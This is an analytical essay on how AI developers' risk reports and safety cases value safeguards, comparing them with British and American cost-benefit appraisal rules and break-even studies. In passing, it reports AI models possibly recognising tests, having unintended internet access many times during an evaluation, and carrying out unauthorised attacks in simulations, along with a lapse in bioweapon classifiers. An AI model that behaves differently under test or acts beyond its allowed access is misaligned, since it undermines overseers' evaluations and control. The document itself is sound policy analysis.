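Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so outsiders would have had reason to ask questions if it had never appeared. The review's slowness was a more practical limitation. METR began it in March and published it on 8 May, and it does not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed a month before publication.

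### More doubt in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August breaks its assessment of misalignment into eight main claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the calculation behind them. Anthropic separates misalignment that it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across many situations and one that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is:

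probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

With numbers for each factor, this formula would give the safety benefit directly. In the invented example, the first two factors would multiply to $400 million and the last would be 25%, so the residual risk would be $100 million and the benefit would be $300 million.

But Anthropic states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It says catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", and harm from unknown, widespread misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "likely" means that mitigations prevent 80% of the expected harm, they reduce risk by a factor of five, and if it means 95%, by a factor of 20. The process industry's cap of 10 for ordinary control systems falls between these two factors.

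Verbal estimates also don't show how the evidence fits together. Anthropic considers widespread, severe misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". It offers four lines of support, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". If these phrases mean 20% and 40%, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the doubts and give about 0.6% if the four lines were independent. Complete overlap would give 20%, which few people would call very unlikely. All four lines draw on Anthropic's experience of training and testing its own models. The company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and such a mistake could weaken more than one line at once.

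Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published between the two Risk Reports, kept the overall rating for alignment risk at "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised it to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz reports that the individual claims still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

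Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's formula shows why this was reasonable. If a company still claims that the probability of a disaster is at most 0.1%, and its confidence in the claim falls from 99.9% to 99%, the upper bound on the probability rises from 0.2% to 1.1%. But a reader of the August rating cannot tell how much of the increase came from doubt and how much from a higher estimate of risk.

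Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but not with all the reasoning. He notes that one of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He also rejects the claim that mitigations are somewhat likely to work against widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. He argues that if Anthropic's tests had missed it, its other defences would probably miss it too. There is some evidence that layers of defence can fail together in this way. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times before this was discovered in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

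The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards against biological weapons. The blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February report had credited the classifiers while they were not running on part of the company's traffic.

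Red-teaming the public product would not have revealed this gap, because such tests measure how well a classifier works where it is switched on. The evidence lacked a check that the classifier covered every route to the model. The harm from such a gap depends on who uses it. In the invented example, if one of the 20 attempts each year went through an unprotected route, expected harm would rise from $100 million to $115 million. If attackers learned of the route and five used it, expected harm would be $175 million, above the $150 million limit. Contractors may be less likely than anonymous users to attempt an attack, but Anthropic's argument for its classifiers had not relied on that.

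METR also reviewed the August report's misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto and again removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk is low. If so, this matches the earlier reviews, in which METR accepted the rating but not all of the argument for it. Because METR relied on Anthropic's own account, it could test the reasoning but could not discover a fault that the company had missed, such as a classifier that was not running.

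Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In an independent review of the public evidence, MCNAIR objected that this conclusion relied heavily on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, swapping one expert for another could change the result.

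### Decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides whether a model's safeguards as a whole are sufficient, instead of rating the risk. This ties the assessment to an action but doesn't show how far the risk is below the limit. In the invented example, a company with a $150 million limit could call its safeguards sufficient whether the residual risk was estimated at $149 million or $15 million. If the estimate was $149 million, a small underestimate would mean that the assistant's actual risk was over the limit.

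The combined judgment also makes it hard to tell how much each safeguard contributes. For example, OpenAI might judge that a classifier, account bans and refusal training are sufficient together. An outsider could not tell whether the company would still release the model if the bans stopped working, or whether the classifier provides nearly all the protection. Clymer and colleagues' method would show this by measuring how much each safeguard delays an attacker.

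OpenAI has called for training runs to have structured safety documentation first and full safety cases later. The difference affects how much credit mitigations receive. A developer can document an isolated environment, a monitoring system and an emergency stop without claiming that they reduce risk to any particular level, but a safety case must make and defend such a claim. Training also needs different evidence from deployment, because banning users or checking their identities can't stop a model from causing harm before it has any users.

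Outsiders have supplied some of the clearest figures on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including the rate of unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. These figures measure the model's behaviour in tests. To calculate residual risk from them, OpenAI would also need to estimate how often similar situations arise in practice, how often its safeguards would stop an attack, and how much damage the remaining attacks would do.

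David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one on Astra, resigned in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson believes AI companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to include changes to their culture as well as rules and laws. His warning deserves attention because he knew how OpenAI produced its assessments, though it does not show which safeguard is weaker than OpenAI claims, or by how much. But staff carry out many of the procedures that a safety case relies on, so a poor safety culture could weaken several of them at once.

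Google DeepMind's framework also leads to a decision, which the company can justify by comparing its model's risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument but also calls for the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk and, where the comparison plays a major role, to get approval from its board and trust.

A comparison with competitors is hard to support with evidence. DeepMind could hire a red team to attack another company's public assistant, but it could not see how that company monitors use or how quickly it bans abusive users. If DeepMind underestimated those safeguards, it would overestimate the competitor's risk and make its own model look safer by comparison. The comparison would also be a poor measure of the benefit of DeepMind's mitigations, because a model with no safeguards could add less risk than a competitor's simply by being less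 capable.

An outside assessor can apply the same standard to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. A shared assessment makes the companies easier to compare, because each may define "low" risk differently. It also reduces the disadvantage of being candid, since a company that published less might look safer only because outsiders had found fewer faults. Anthropic, for example, publishes a great deal that critics can examine, and Mowshowitz credits it with disclosing alarming information that it could have kept private.

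### Words or numbers

The developers' approaches differ in what they count and how they state the result:

| Assessment | Mitigations considered | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Classifiers, monitoring, audits, security | Capability tests, red-teaming, alignment tests, staff survey | Four ratings, from "very low" to "low" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 (misalignment only) | Monitoring, isolated environments, code review, blocking classifiers | Alignment tests, experience with earlier models, tests of monitoring | "Low" |
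| OpenAI's framework | All safeguards around a model, taken together | Capability tests, judgment of the combined safeguards | Safeguards are sufficient or not |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Deployment safeguards, security for model weights | Safety case, possibly with a comparison to competitors | Model is ready for release or not |

None of these conclusions gives a risk reduction that an appraiser could set against a cost.

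The best argument for describing risk in words is that the available numbers are so poor. In Parry and colleagues' survey, forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak varied so widely that if a company reported an annual risk of 0.1%, many informed people would consider it wrong by a factor of ten or more. Readers might remember the figure and forget the caveats, as analysts did with published failure rates in the process industry. Koessler and colleagues' warning also applies, because a numerical limit would give a company a reason to produce estimates just below it.

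Words can also express uncertainty that a single number would leave out. Anthropic describes its assessment of novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty," which shows that it is less confident in this assessment than in the others. Using words also let the company raise a rating in August in response to its incidents without estimating how much the probability had changed.

This flexibility makes a verbal rating almost impossible to prove wrong. A company that puts the chance of a serious incident below 1% a year has clearly made a mistake if three occur in five years, but one that calls the risk "low" can reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. Verbal ratings also make it hard to measure changes in risk. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold, and these would justify very different spending on safeguards.

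A risk rating can change its meaning when a company redefines the threat being rated. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams. Since May, it has covered models that could substitute for rare human experts. The newer test is narrower in at least one respect, since a model might be very helpful without being able to substitute for an expert. If the company gave the threat the same rating under both definitions, a reader could not infer that the risk had stayed the same.

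Ratings are also hard to combine. A company might face 20 separate threats and rate each one "low". If "low" meant a 0.1% chance per year, the chance of at least one occurring in a given year would be about 2%, assuming the threats are independent. If it meant 1%, the chance would be about 18%. The ratings would be identical in both cases, but in the second, a disaster would occur about every five years on average.

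A company that does not trust a precise estimate could still define its risk ratings as ranges and rate the risk with and without its safeguards. In the invented example, suppose "low" meant an expected harm of $50 million to $150 million a year, and "high" meant $300 million to $500 million. If the safeguards moved the risk from "high" to "low", they would reduce expected harm by $150 million to $450 million a year. They cost $90 million, so the company could justify buying them without knowing where in either range the risk lay.

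## How government appraisal classes benefits that cannot be priced

Government economists often have to weigh a monetary cost against a benefit with no agreed price, such as national security or an unspoilt view. They have rules for including such a benefit without claiming to know its value. British transport economists also sort benefits by how strong the evidence for each estimate is.

### Money, other numbers, words

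HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the British government's guide to appraisal, which departments must follow when they plan significant spending. It also covers impact assessments for new regulations, so it would apply to a British rule that required AI companies to install safeguards. Under the guide, appraisers should value each benefit in money where they can, and otherwise in some other unit, such as the number of species a project would harm. If the evidence does not support any number, they should describe the benefit in words.

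The benefits of safeguards on an AI assistant could be described at any of these levels. An appraiser might write that the safeguards prevent $300 million of harm a year, that they delay an attacker by three weeks for every ten answers, or that they make a serious attack harder. Only the first estimate can be compared directly with a cost of $90 million.

The main obstacle to appraising an AI safeguard is that nobody knows how many deaths it prevents. Preventing a death has no market price, but British officials already have a standard value for it, based on what small reductions in risk are worth. HM Treasury warns that leaving this value out would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The difficulty is different for a new road that changes a view, because engineers can usually predict the change but people disagree about what the view is worth.

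National security is a closer parallel. HM Treasury considers it generally impossible to price, partly because any one project's contribution is hard to estimate. Defence planners therefore tend to use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to get the same result. An AI company could compare safeguards this way if they slowed attackers equally. If one cost $90 million a year and another $3 million, the company should choose the cheaper one, but the comparison would not show whether either was worth buying.

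American agencies follow a similar sequence. In January 2025, an executive order required the White House budget office to reinstate the 2003 version of its guidance, Circular A-4, in place of a 2023 revision. Under the 2003 version, agencies should monetise what they can, quantify what they cannot monetise and describe the rest. A federal appeals court accepted a description of benefits in 2013, when it upheld a rule that made some investment funds register and report data. The regulator had only described how the rule would help to prevent a financial crisis. The European Commission's 2023 Better Regulation toolbox also calls for monetary estimates where they are feasible and proportionate.

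An appraisal can exclude some benefits before anyone tries to value them. With few exceptions, a British appraisal counts only effects on UK residents, and the standard appraisal period for a regulation is 10 years. Less than 1% of the world's population lives in the UK, so if a safeguard prevented deaths spread evenly across the world's population, a British appraisal would count fewer than one in 100 of them.

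### Four classes of evidence

The Department for Transport's *Value for Money Framework* (2024) sorts the effects of a transport scheme into four classes by how well established the method for valuing them is. Appraisers then calculate up to three benefit-cost ratios, each adding a class with weaker evidence.

| Class | Evidence for the monetary value | Examples | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
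| Established | Accepted, well researched and tested | Journey times, accidents, noise | Initial ratio and both later ones |
| Evolving | Some evidence, but less widely accepted | Labour supply, reliability of road journeys | Adjusted and indicative ratios |
| Indicative | Methods still developing, size very uncertain | Property development that depends on the scheme | Indicative ratio, after checks |
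| Not monetised | No monetary value reliable enough to use | Biodiversity, personal security, townscape | Judgement of the final category |

The same benefit can fall into different classes. More reliable journeys count as established for railways but evolving for roads, because models of road reliability are less certain. Accidents are in the top class, so a safety benefit can qualify for that class with enough evidence.

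An indicative benefit must pass several checks before it can be included in a ratio. The scheme's promoters must explain the economic reasoning, follow the Green Book's valuation rules, use a robust model, and show how the result changes with the main assumptions. They also normally need a review by someone outside their organisation and the project team. A benefit that fails some of these checks can still influence the final judgement, but it must always have sound reasoning and proper valuation.

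The adjusted ratio determines a provisional category:

| Category | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Very High | 4 or more |
| High | 2 to just under 4 |
| Medium | 1.5 to just under 2 |
| Low | 1 to just under 1.5 |
| Poor | 0 to just under 1 |
| Very Poor | Below 0 |

These boundaries come from the November 2024 edition. The department's web page, *DfT value for money framework* (2017), lists a further update in May 2025.

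The rules apply to spending from Britain's transport budget and don't even cover transport regulations, so their use here is only an illustration. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example prevent $300 million of harm a year and cost $90 million. Of the $300 million, $120 million rests on well-tested evidence, $60 million on a newer method with some support, and $120 million on a method that is still experimental.

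| Benefits counted | Total | Ratio | Category implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | $120 million | 1.33 | Low |
| Established and evolving | $180 million | 2.0 | High |
| Established, evolving and indicative | $300 million | 3.33 | High |

The $60 million of evolving benefit moves the safeguards from Low to High, skipping Medium. The indicative benefit is twice as large but doesn't change the category, because a Very High rating would require $360 million in total benefits. The adjusted ratio is exactly on the boundary between Medium and High, so a 1% rise in cost would lower the provisional category to Medium.

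This division is generous to the safeguards, because the Department for Transport requires "tried-and-tested" methods for its top class and no method for valuing an AI safeguard yet meets that standard. A strict appraiser might class the whole $300 million as indicative. The initial and adjusted ratios would then be zero, the provisional category would be Poor, and the outcome would depend entirely on the final judgement.

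### How the final category can change

The Department for Transport's *Value for Money Supplementary guidance on categories* (2024) recommends using "switching values" to make that judgement. Appraisers work out how far benefits or costs would have to change to move the scheme into another category, then judge how likely that change is.

In one of the department's hypothetical examples, a scheme costs £1 billion and has an adjusted ratio of 1.8, so it needs another £200 million of benefits to move from Medium to High. The scheme would also make some property development possible. Under eight sets of assumptions, that development is worth between £188 million and £3 billion. The department considers the lowest estimate unreasonably cautious. The other seven are all above £200 million, so the appraisers class the scheme as High without having to decide which of them is right.

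Benefits without a monetary value go through a similar process. Appraisers first rate each one on a seven-point scale from "large adverse" to "large beneficial". In another example, new lighting and cameras have a "large beneficial" effect on security, while the scheme has a "moderate adverse" effect on historic buildings. The appraisers lower the scheme from High to Medium, even though the ratings add up to a positive total. They judge that the damage to the buildings outweighs the security benefit, partly because surveys suggest that people value the buildings highly. The department warns that the same rating can mean different amounts of welfare for different effects. Likewise, a "high" rating for a classifier might not be comparable to a "high" rating for a staff reporting channel.

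If two categories are about equally likely, or nobody knows which is more likely, appraisers can report a hybrid such as "Medium-High". This would suit the invented safeguards, whose ratio is exactly 2.0. Appraisers can also state how likely each category is, which gives readers more information than a single category.

The guidance contains a mathematical mistake that matters when costs are uncertain. The department defines a category by the expected value of the benefit-cost ratio, and claims that this equals expected benefit divided by expected cost if benefit and cost are uncorrelated. Suppose the benefit is $180 million and the cost is equally likely to be $60 million or $120 million. Expected benefit divided by expected cost is 2.0, but the ratio will be either 3.0 or 1.5, which average 2.25. The 2.0 is the better guide because it compares the total benefit a buyer can expect with the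 total cost. Averaging the ratios from a simulation would therefore make the safeguards look better than they are.

When there is too little evidence to monetise the main benefits, the Department for Transport allows an assessment without monetary values. This assessment usually puts the measure in one of two categories, "Economically Positive" or "Economically Negative". Appraisers must explain how the measure would produce its benefits and may discuss what those benefits would need to be worth. For many AI mitigations, such as a staff reporting channel, the evidence may support only a conclusion this coarse.

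### Opposite effects in safety cases and appraisals

An author who doubts a benefit can leave it out of a safety case or an appraisal, but the consequences are very different. In the invented example, unmitigated risk is $400 million a year, and this is what happens as the authors count less of the safeguards' benefit:

| Benefit counted | Residual risk in the safety case | Benefit minus cost in the appraisal |
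|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $100 million | $210 million |
| $180 million | $220 million | $90 million |
| $120 million | $280 million | $30 million |
| None | $400 million | −$90 million |

With a limit of $150 million, the safety case succeeds only if it includes almost the whole benefit. Otherwise, the company has to add protection, restrict access or delay the release. Leaving an unverified benefit out of the safety case overstates the residual risk, which favours caution, but leaving it out of the appraisal understates the value of the safeguards. If the appraiser counts none of the benefit, the company saves $90 million and releases the assistant unprotected, or never develops the safeguards that would have made it safe to release.

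Weak evidence counts against a dangerous activity in a safety case but against protection in an appraisal of a safeguard, because the safety case has to justify the activity and the appraisal has to justify the safeguard. Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule keeps weak evidence from counting against protection by making the company justify refusing a safeguard, but an ordinary appraisal has no presumption that the safeguard should be adopted.

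If the safeguards already exist, leaving out some of their benefits makes removing them look better. The Department for Transport has separate categories for proposals that save money. It calls a cut potentially efficient if the lost benefits are worth up to 1.5 times the savings, because the money could do more good in a scheme rated Medium or better. Scrapping the hypothetical safeguards would save $90 million. An appraiser who counted only the $120 million of established benefit would get a ratio of 1.33 and might recommend the cut. Counting $180 million would give a ratio of 2.0, and the cut would be rated Poor.

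Leaving a mitigation out of a safety case also weakens the incentive to fund it. A company that cares only about getting its safety case accepted will spend its money on the mitigations that count and neglect the rest, even if a reporting channel that doesn't count would prevent more harm per dollar.

A company can reasonably count $120 million of benefit in its safety case and use its best estimate of $300 million in its appraisal, provided that it explains the difference. Readers should be suspicious if the safety case uses the larger figure.

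### Arguments for leaving benefits out

One reason to exclude uncertain benefits is that they often overlap with benefits already in the total. Transport appraisers can estimate the productivity gained when a scheme brings existing firms effectively closer together, or a broader gain that also includes the effect of firms relocating. The broader figure contains the narrower one, so the department tells appraisers not to add the two. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections could overlap in the same way, because both might reveal the same flaw.

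A benefit in one place may also be offset by a loss elsewhere. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) explains that private investment attracted by a scheme usually displaces other activity. Appraisers leave such effects out unless they have evidence of a net gain. The equivalent for AI is an attacker who switches to another company's assistant. By this reasoning, a company should have to show that its safeguards prevent attacks instead of diverting them.

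Another reason for excluding a benefit is that the estimate may be optimistic. HM Treasury reports that benefits typically turn out lower than appraisers expected, and requires an explicit reduction based on the organisation's past errors. In the invented example, a 40% reduction would leave $180 million of benefit, still twice the cost, and even a 70% reduction would leave enough to cover the cost. Excluding the benefit amounts to a 100% reduction, which is hard to defend if there is any evidence that the safeguards work.

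AI companies have no record of past errors to use. The closest substitute may be Parry and colleagues' survey, whose median respondent overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory. An appraiser could reasonably make a large reduction on that basis, but its size would still be a guess.

The people who estimate a benefit may also want the measure to go ahead. If the company in the invented example needed a High rating but had established only $120 million of benefit, a supporter of the safeguards would have an incentive to find another $60 million. Independent review is a better remedy than excluding uncertain estimates, because a reviewer can reject a bad estimate and keep a good one. Review would be especially important for AI safeguards, since the company that builds them usually also holds most of the evidence.

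### Arguments for counting them

The main argument against excluding a benefit from the total is that doing so implicitly values it at zero, which is often a worse estimate than a rough guess. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025) stresses that appraisers should not consider only effects with monetary values.

Describing a benefit in words may not solve the problem, because decision-makers may look only at the benefit-cost ratio. The Department for Transport's *NATA Refresh* (2009) discussed complaints that effects without monetary values might get too little weight. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) still found too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios. The *Transport Appraisal Review* panel thought highly of the Department for Transport's methods overall, but found it unclear how appraisers should combine monetary results with qualitative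 judgements.

HM Treasury now tells appraisers not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. A proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has significant benefits that nobody can price. The Department for Transport's categories do not fit this advice well, because they start from thresholds and label any ratio between zero and one "Poor", even though the final judgement can change the label. In *Forthcoming change* (2026), the department announced updates to its analysis guidance to match the new Green Book. These cover matters such as discount rates and private finance, but do not change the categories.

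Experts also disagree about comparing ratios between different kinds of project. HM Treasury says the ratios are only for comparing ways to meet the same objectives. The *Transport Appraisal Review* panel thinks they are comparable across most of the transport budget and could help to divide it. Extending the panel's approach to AI safety would be risky. Researchers have studied the value of travel time for decades, so a road scheme would have far more established benefits than an AI safeguard that prevented the same amount of harm.

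In a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Gibson and Tang argue that standard cost-benefit analysis does not suit AI regulation, because its effects are so uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They favour caution, better qualitative reasoning and treating regulation as a "real option", which the government can expand, revise or abandon as it learns more.

An unproven safeguard can be worth buying if the company can cancel it later. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the invented safeguards prevent $300 million of harm a year and a 75% chance that they prevent nothing. The expected benefit is $75 million a year, less than the $90 million annual cost, so a five-year commitment would lose $75 million on average. If the company could instead learn after one year whether the safeguards worked, and cancel them if they didn't, it would lose $15 million on average in the first year,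 then have a 25% chance of gaining $210 million a year for the next four years. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain over the five years is $195 million.

An appraiser who excluded the benefit for lack of evidence would never approve the trial that could provide that evidence. But the calculation depends on the company learning the answer. It would learn very little from a year without attacks, so it would have to pay for good tests as well. HM Treasury also warns that the probabilities in real options analysis can make it look more accurate than it is.

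### Scores instead of prices

Multi-criteria analysis seems to avoid the need for prices. Assessors score each option on several criteria, weight each criterion and add up the results. The European Commission's toolbox lists it as a method for comparing policies, but HM Treasury recommends against simple weighting and scoring because this approach has no objective basis and can make decisions less transparent.

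The method can be tested on a case where the right answer is known. Suppose the company in the invented example could also buy lighter safeguards, which cost $30 million and prevent $200 million of harm. Each option is scored on cost and safety, which have equal weight. On each criterion, the best option scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the third scores in proportion to where it falls between them.

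| Option | Benefit minus cost | Cost score | Safety score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Lighter safeguards | $170 million | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Full safeguards | $210 million | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With equal weights, the full safeguards only tie with having no safeguards, even though they have the largest net benefit. Despite looking neutral, equal weights value each dollar of harm at 30 cents here, because they treat preventing $300 million of harm as worth no more than saving $90 million.

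The ranking can also change when someone adds an option that nobody should choose. Suppose a fourth set of safeguards costs $300 million and prevents $310 million of harm. Adding it extends the cost scale, so the full safeguards now score 70 on cost instead of 0. Their average rises to 83, ahead of the lighter safeguards at 77, although neither set has changed. A company could add such an option to get the ranking it wanted.

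The inputs would also be a problem, because the most readily available scores for AI mitigations come from surveys such as Uuk and colleagues', which do not measure how much harm a mitigation prevents.

HM Treasury accepts a more careful version, multi-criteria decision analysis, for narrowing a long list of options with an expert facilitator's help. It uses "swing weighting", which weights each criterion by how much it matters to move from the worst option to the best on that criterion. For the three original options, the swing is $300 million on safety and $90 million on cost, so the weights are 77% and 23%. The full safeguards then score 77, the lighter ones 67 and no safeguards 23, which is the correct order. But the assessors could set those weights only because they already knew how much harm the safeguards prevented and what preventing it was worth.

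## Cost-benefit studies of AI safety measures

Break-even analysis, unlike swing weighting, starts from the cost of a measure. An analyst divides the cost by the harm at stake to find the smallest share of the harm that the measure must prevent to cover its cost, then judges whether it could plausibly prevent that much. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this approach to American agencies when they can't put a price on important benefits.

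### The break-even calculation

In the invented example, the assistant without safeguards adds $360 million a year to expected harm, which is the unmitigated risk of $400 million minus the baseline risk of $40 million. The safeguards cost $90 million, so they are worth buying if they remove at least 25% of the added risk. The company estimates that they remove $300 million, or 83%. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the safeguards would remove $100 million of expected harm, which is more than they cost.

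Testers can convert the 25% into a measurable delay for attackers. It corresponds to lowering the average success rate from 2% to 1.55%, which the safeguards would do if evading them added two days to every week of an attacker's work. The safety case requires a delay of about 12 days per week of work. If a red team measured a delay of five days, the company should buy the safeguards but not rely on them to meet its $150 million limit.

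The analyst therefore doesn't have to estimate how effective the safeguards are, only whether they are above or below a threshold. But the threshold depends on the size of the risk, and the number of attempts a year is one of the least certain inputs:

| Attempts a year | Risk added without safeguards | Reduction needed to justify $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $720 million | 12.5% |
| 20 | $360 million | 25% |
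| 10 | $180 million | 50% |
| 5 | $90 million | 100% |
| 2 | $36 million | Impossible |

Calculating the break-even threshold doesn't require knowing how likely an attack is. If each successful attack costs $1 billion, the safeguards break even by preventing 0.09 successes a year, or one about every 11 years. But the likelihood matters for judging whether the safeguards could plausibly meet that threshold. They can't prevent one success every 11 years if, without them, the assistant would contribute to only one extra success every 20 years.

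### RAND's studies

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two studies that use this kind of reasoning. In one, from October 2025, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger examined ways to prevent, mitigate and respond to AI disasters. RAND describes their aim as working out what must be true for each approach's benefits to justify its costs.

Jackson and Frelinger compared possible AI incidents with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to estimate a range for the harm. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) reports that the resulting scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. He adds that even the largest would fall well below a national or global catastrophe, but that many of them together could offset much of the benefit of using AI.

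Prevention makes an incident less likely, while response limits the damage once it has begun, but the break-even calculation is the same for both. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost $2 billion, so the expected harm is $200 million. A measure that costs $20 million breaks even if it reduces this by 10%, either by lowering the chance from 10% to 9% or by lowering the damage from $2 billion to $1.8 billion.

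Response measures may be more likely to reach their threshold. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. If that is true of AI agents, there is a limit to what preventive measures can achieve, but backups and emergency plans would still reduce the damage from unforeseen accidents. They would do little against irreversible harm.

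Researchers can also use incident records to check whether a measure reduced frequent accidents, but no such records exist for a disaster that has never happened. If 500 AI incidents a year cost $2 million each, a $50 million measure would have to prevent 25 of them, or 5%, to break even. A fall to 475 could easily be chance, but one year's records would be enough to detect a fall to 400, provided that people reported incidents as reliably as before.

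The second RAND study, from March 2026, is about a major national investment in trustworthy AI research. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the researchers used break-even analysis to test whether the investment could be justified under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

The choice of assumptions can change the answer enormously. For a research programme that costs $10 billion, three illustrative risks give very different thresholds:

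| Harm the programme might prevent | Expected harm | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 accidents costing $1 billion each | $20 billion | 50% |
| A 10% chance of a cyberattack costing $300 billion | $30 billion | 33% |
| A 1% chance that everyone in the United States dies, at $10 million per life | $34 trillion | 0.03% |

The $300 billion in the middle row is in the range suggested by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports his warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling the idea "far-fetched". If the chance were 0.1% instead of 10%, the expected harm would be $300 million, and preventing this attack could not justify the programme by itself.

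In the last row, the programme would pass if it reduced the risk by only 0.03%. Passing is weak support for the programme, because nobody could detect so small a reduction or rule out that the research would slightly increase the risk, for instance by helping companies build more capable models. Almost any other $10 billion programme aimed at the same risk would pass too, so the test doesn't help to choose between them. Break-even analysis is much more useful when the threshold is something like 25% or 50%, which tests or experts have some chance of distinguishing from zero.

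### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes estimating the harm by having the US government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

Under the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers have to analyse attacks that have never occurred. Carpenter's examples in the AI Frontiers newsletter version include a car bomb containing radioactive caesium in Atlanta and a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms at once. An AI-assisted attack might resemble the second, so insurers could reuse some of that analysis.

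The exercise would help most in estimating severity. Insurers know which hospitals, banks and airlines they cover, and could estimate their own losses from a week without cloud computing. But those losses would exclude uninsured harm, and a loss estimate for a given attack doesn't show how likely the attack is. An analyst could still calculate the absolute reduction in the attack's probability that a measure would need to achieve to break even. If the attack would cost $50 billion, a measure costing $500 million would have to lower the attack's probability by one percentage point.

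Insurers may be unable to supply the probability. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that they struggle with AI because the threats are new, poorly understood and thinly documented. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for the American industry, has released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Some large insurers have asked regulators for permission to do the same. A company may refuse to cover a risk because it can't tell how large the losses would be, so these steps don't show that insurers expect heavy losses.

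### Jones on the value of avoiding catastrophe

Analysts use the value of a statistical life to assess risks to human life. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces the idea with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. Suppose an airbag costs $500 and lowers the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 20,000. If 20,000 people buy one, they spend $10 million and prevent one death on average. Officials who value a statistical life at $10 million would consider the airbags just worth the money.

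Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same value of $10 million per life to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that amount over 20 years gives about 5% of GDP a year. Jones, a growth economist, also built a formal model. In most of the scenarios and parameter combinations he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing.

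Jones notes that the 5% figure depends on how effective the spending is. The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole of a 1% risk, and real spending would remove only part of it. A break-even calculation shows how large a part would be enough. With GDP of about $90,000 per person, spending 1% of it for 20 years costs $18,000 each. At $10 million per life, this has to lower everyone's chance of death by 0.18 percentage points. The table ignores economic growth and discounting:

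| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone | Cut needed to justify 1% of GDP a year | Cut needed to justify 5% of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 9% |

At a 1% risk, spending 5% of GDP is justified only if it removes nearly all of the risk. Spending 1% of GDP is easier to defend, but it would still have to cut the risk by 18%, a substantial achievement for a field that can't yet measure its effect on this risk. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as uncertain, and so gives no figure to compare with the 18%.

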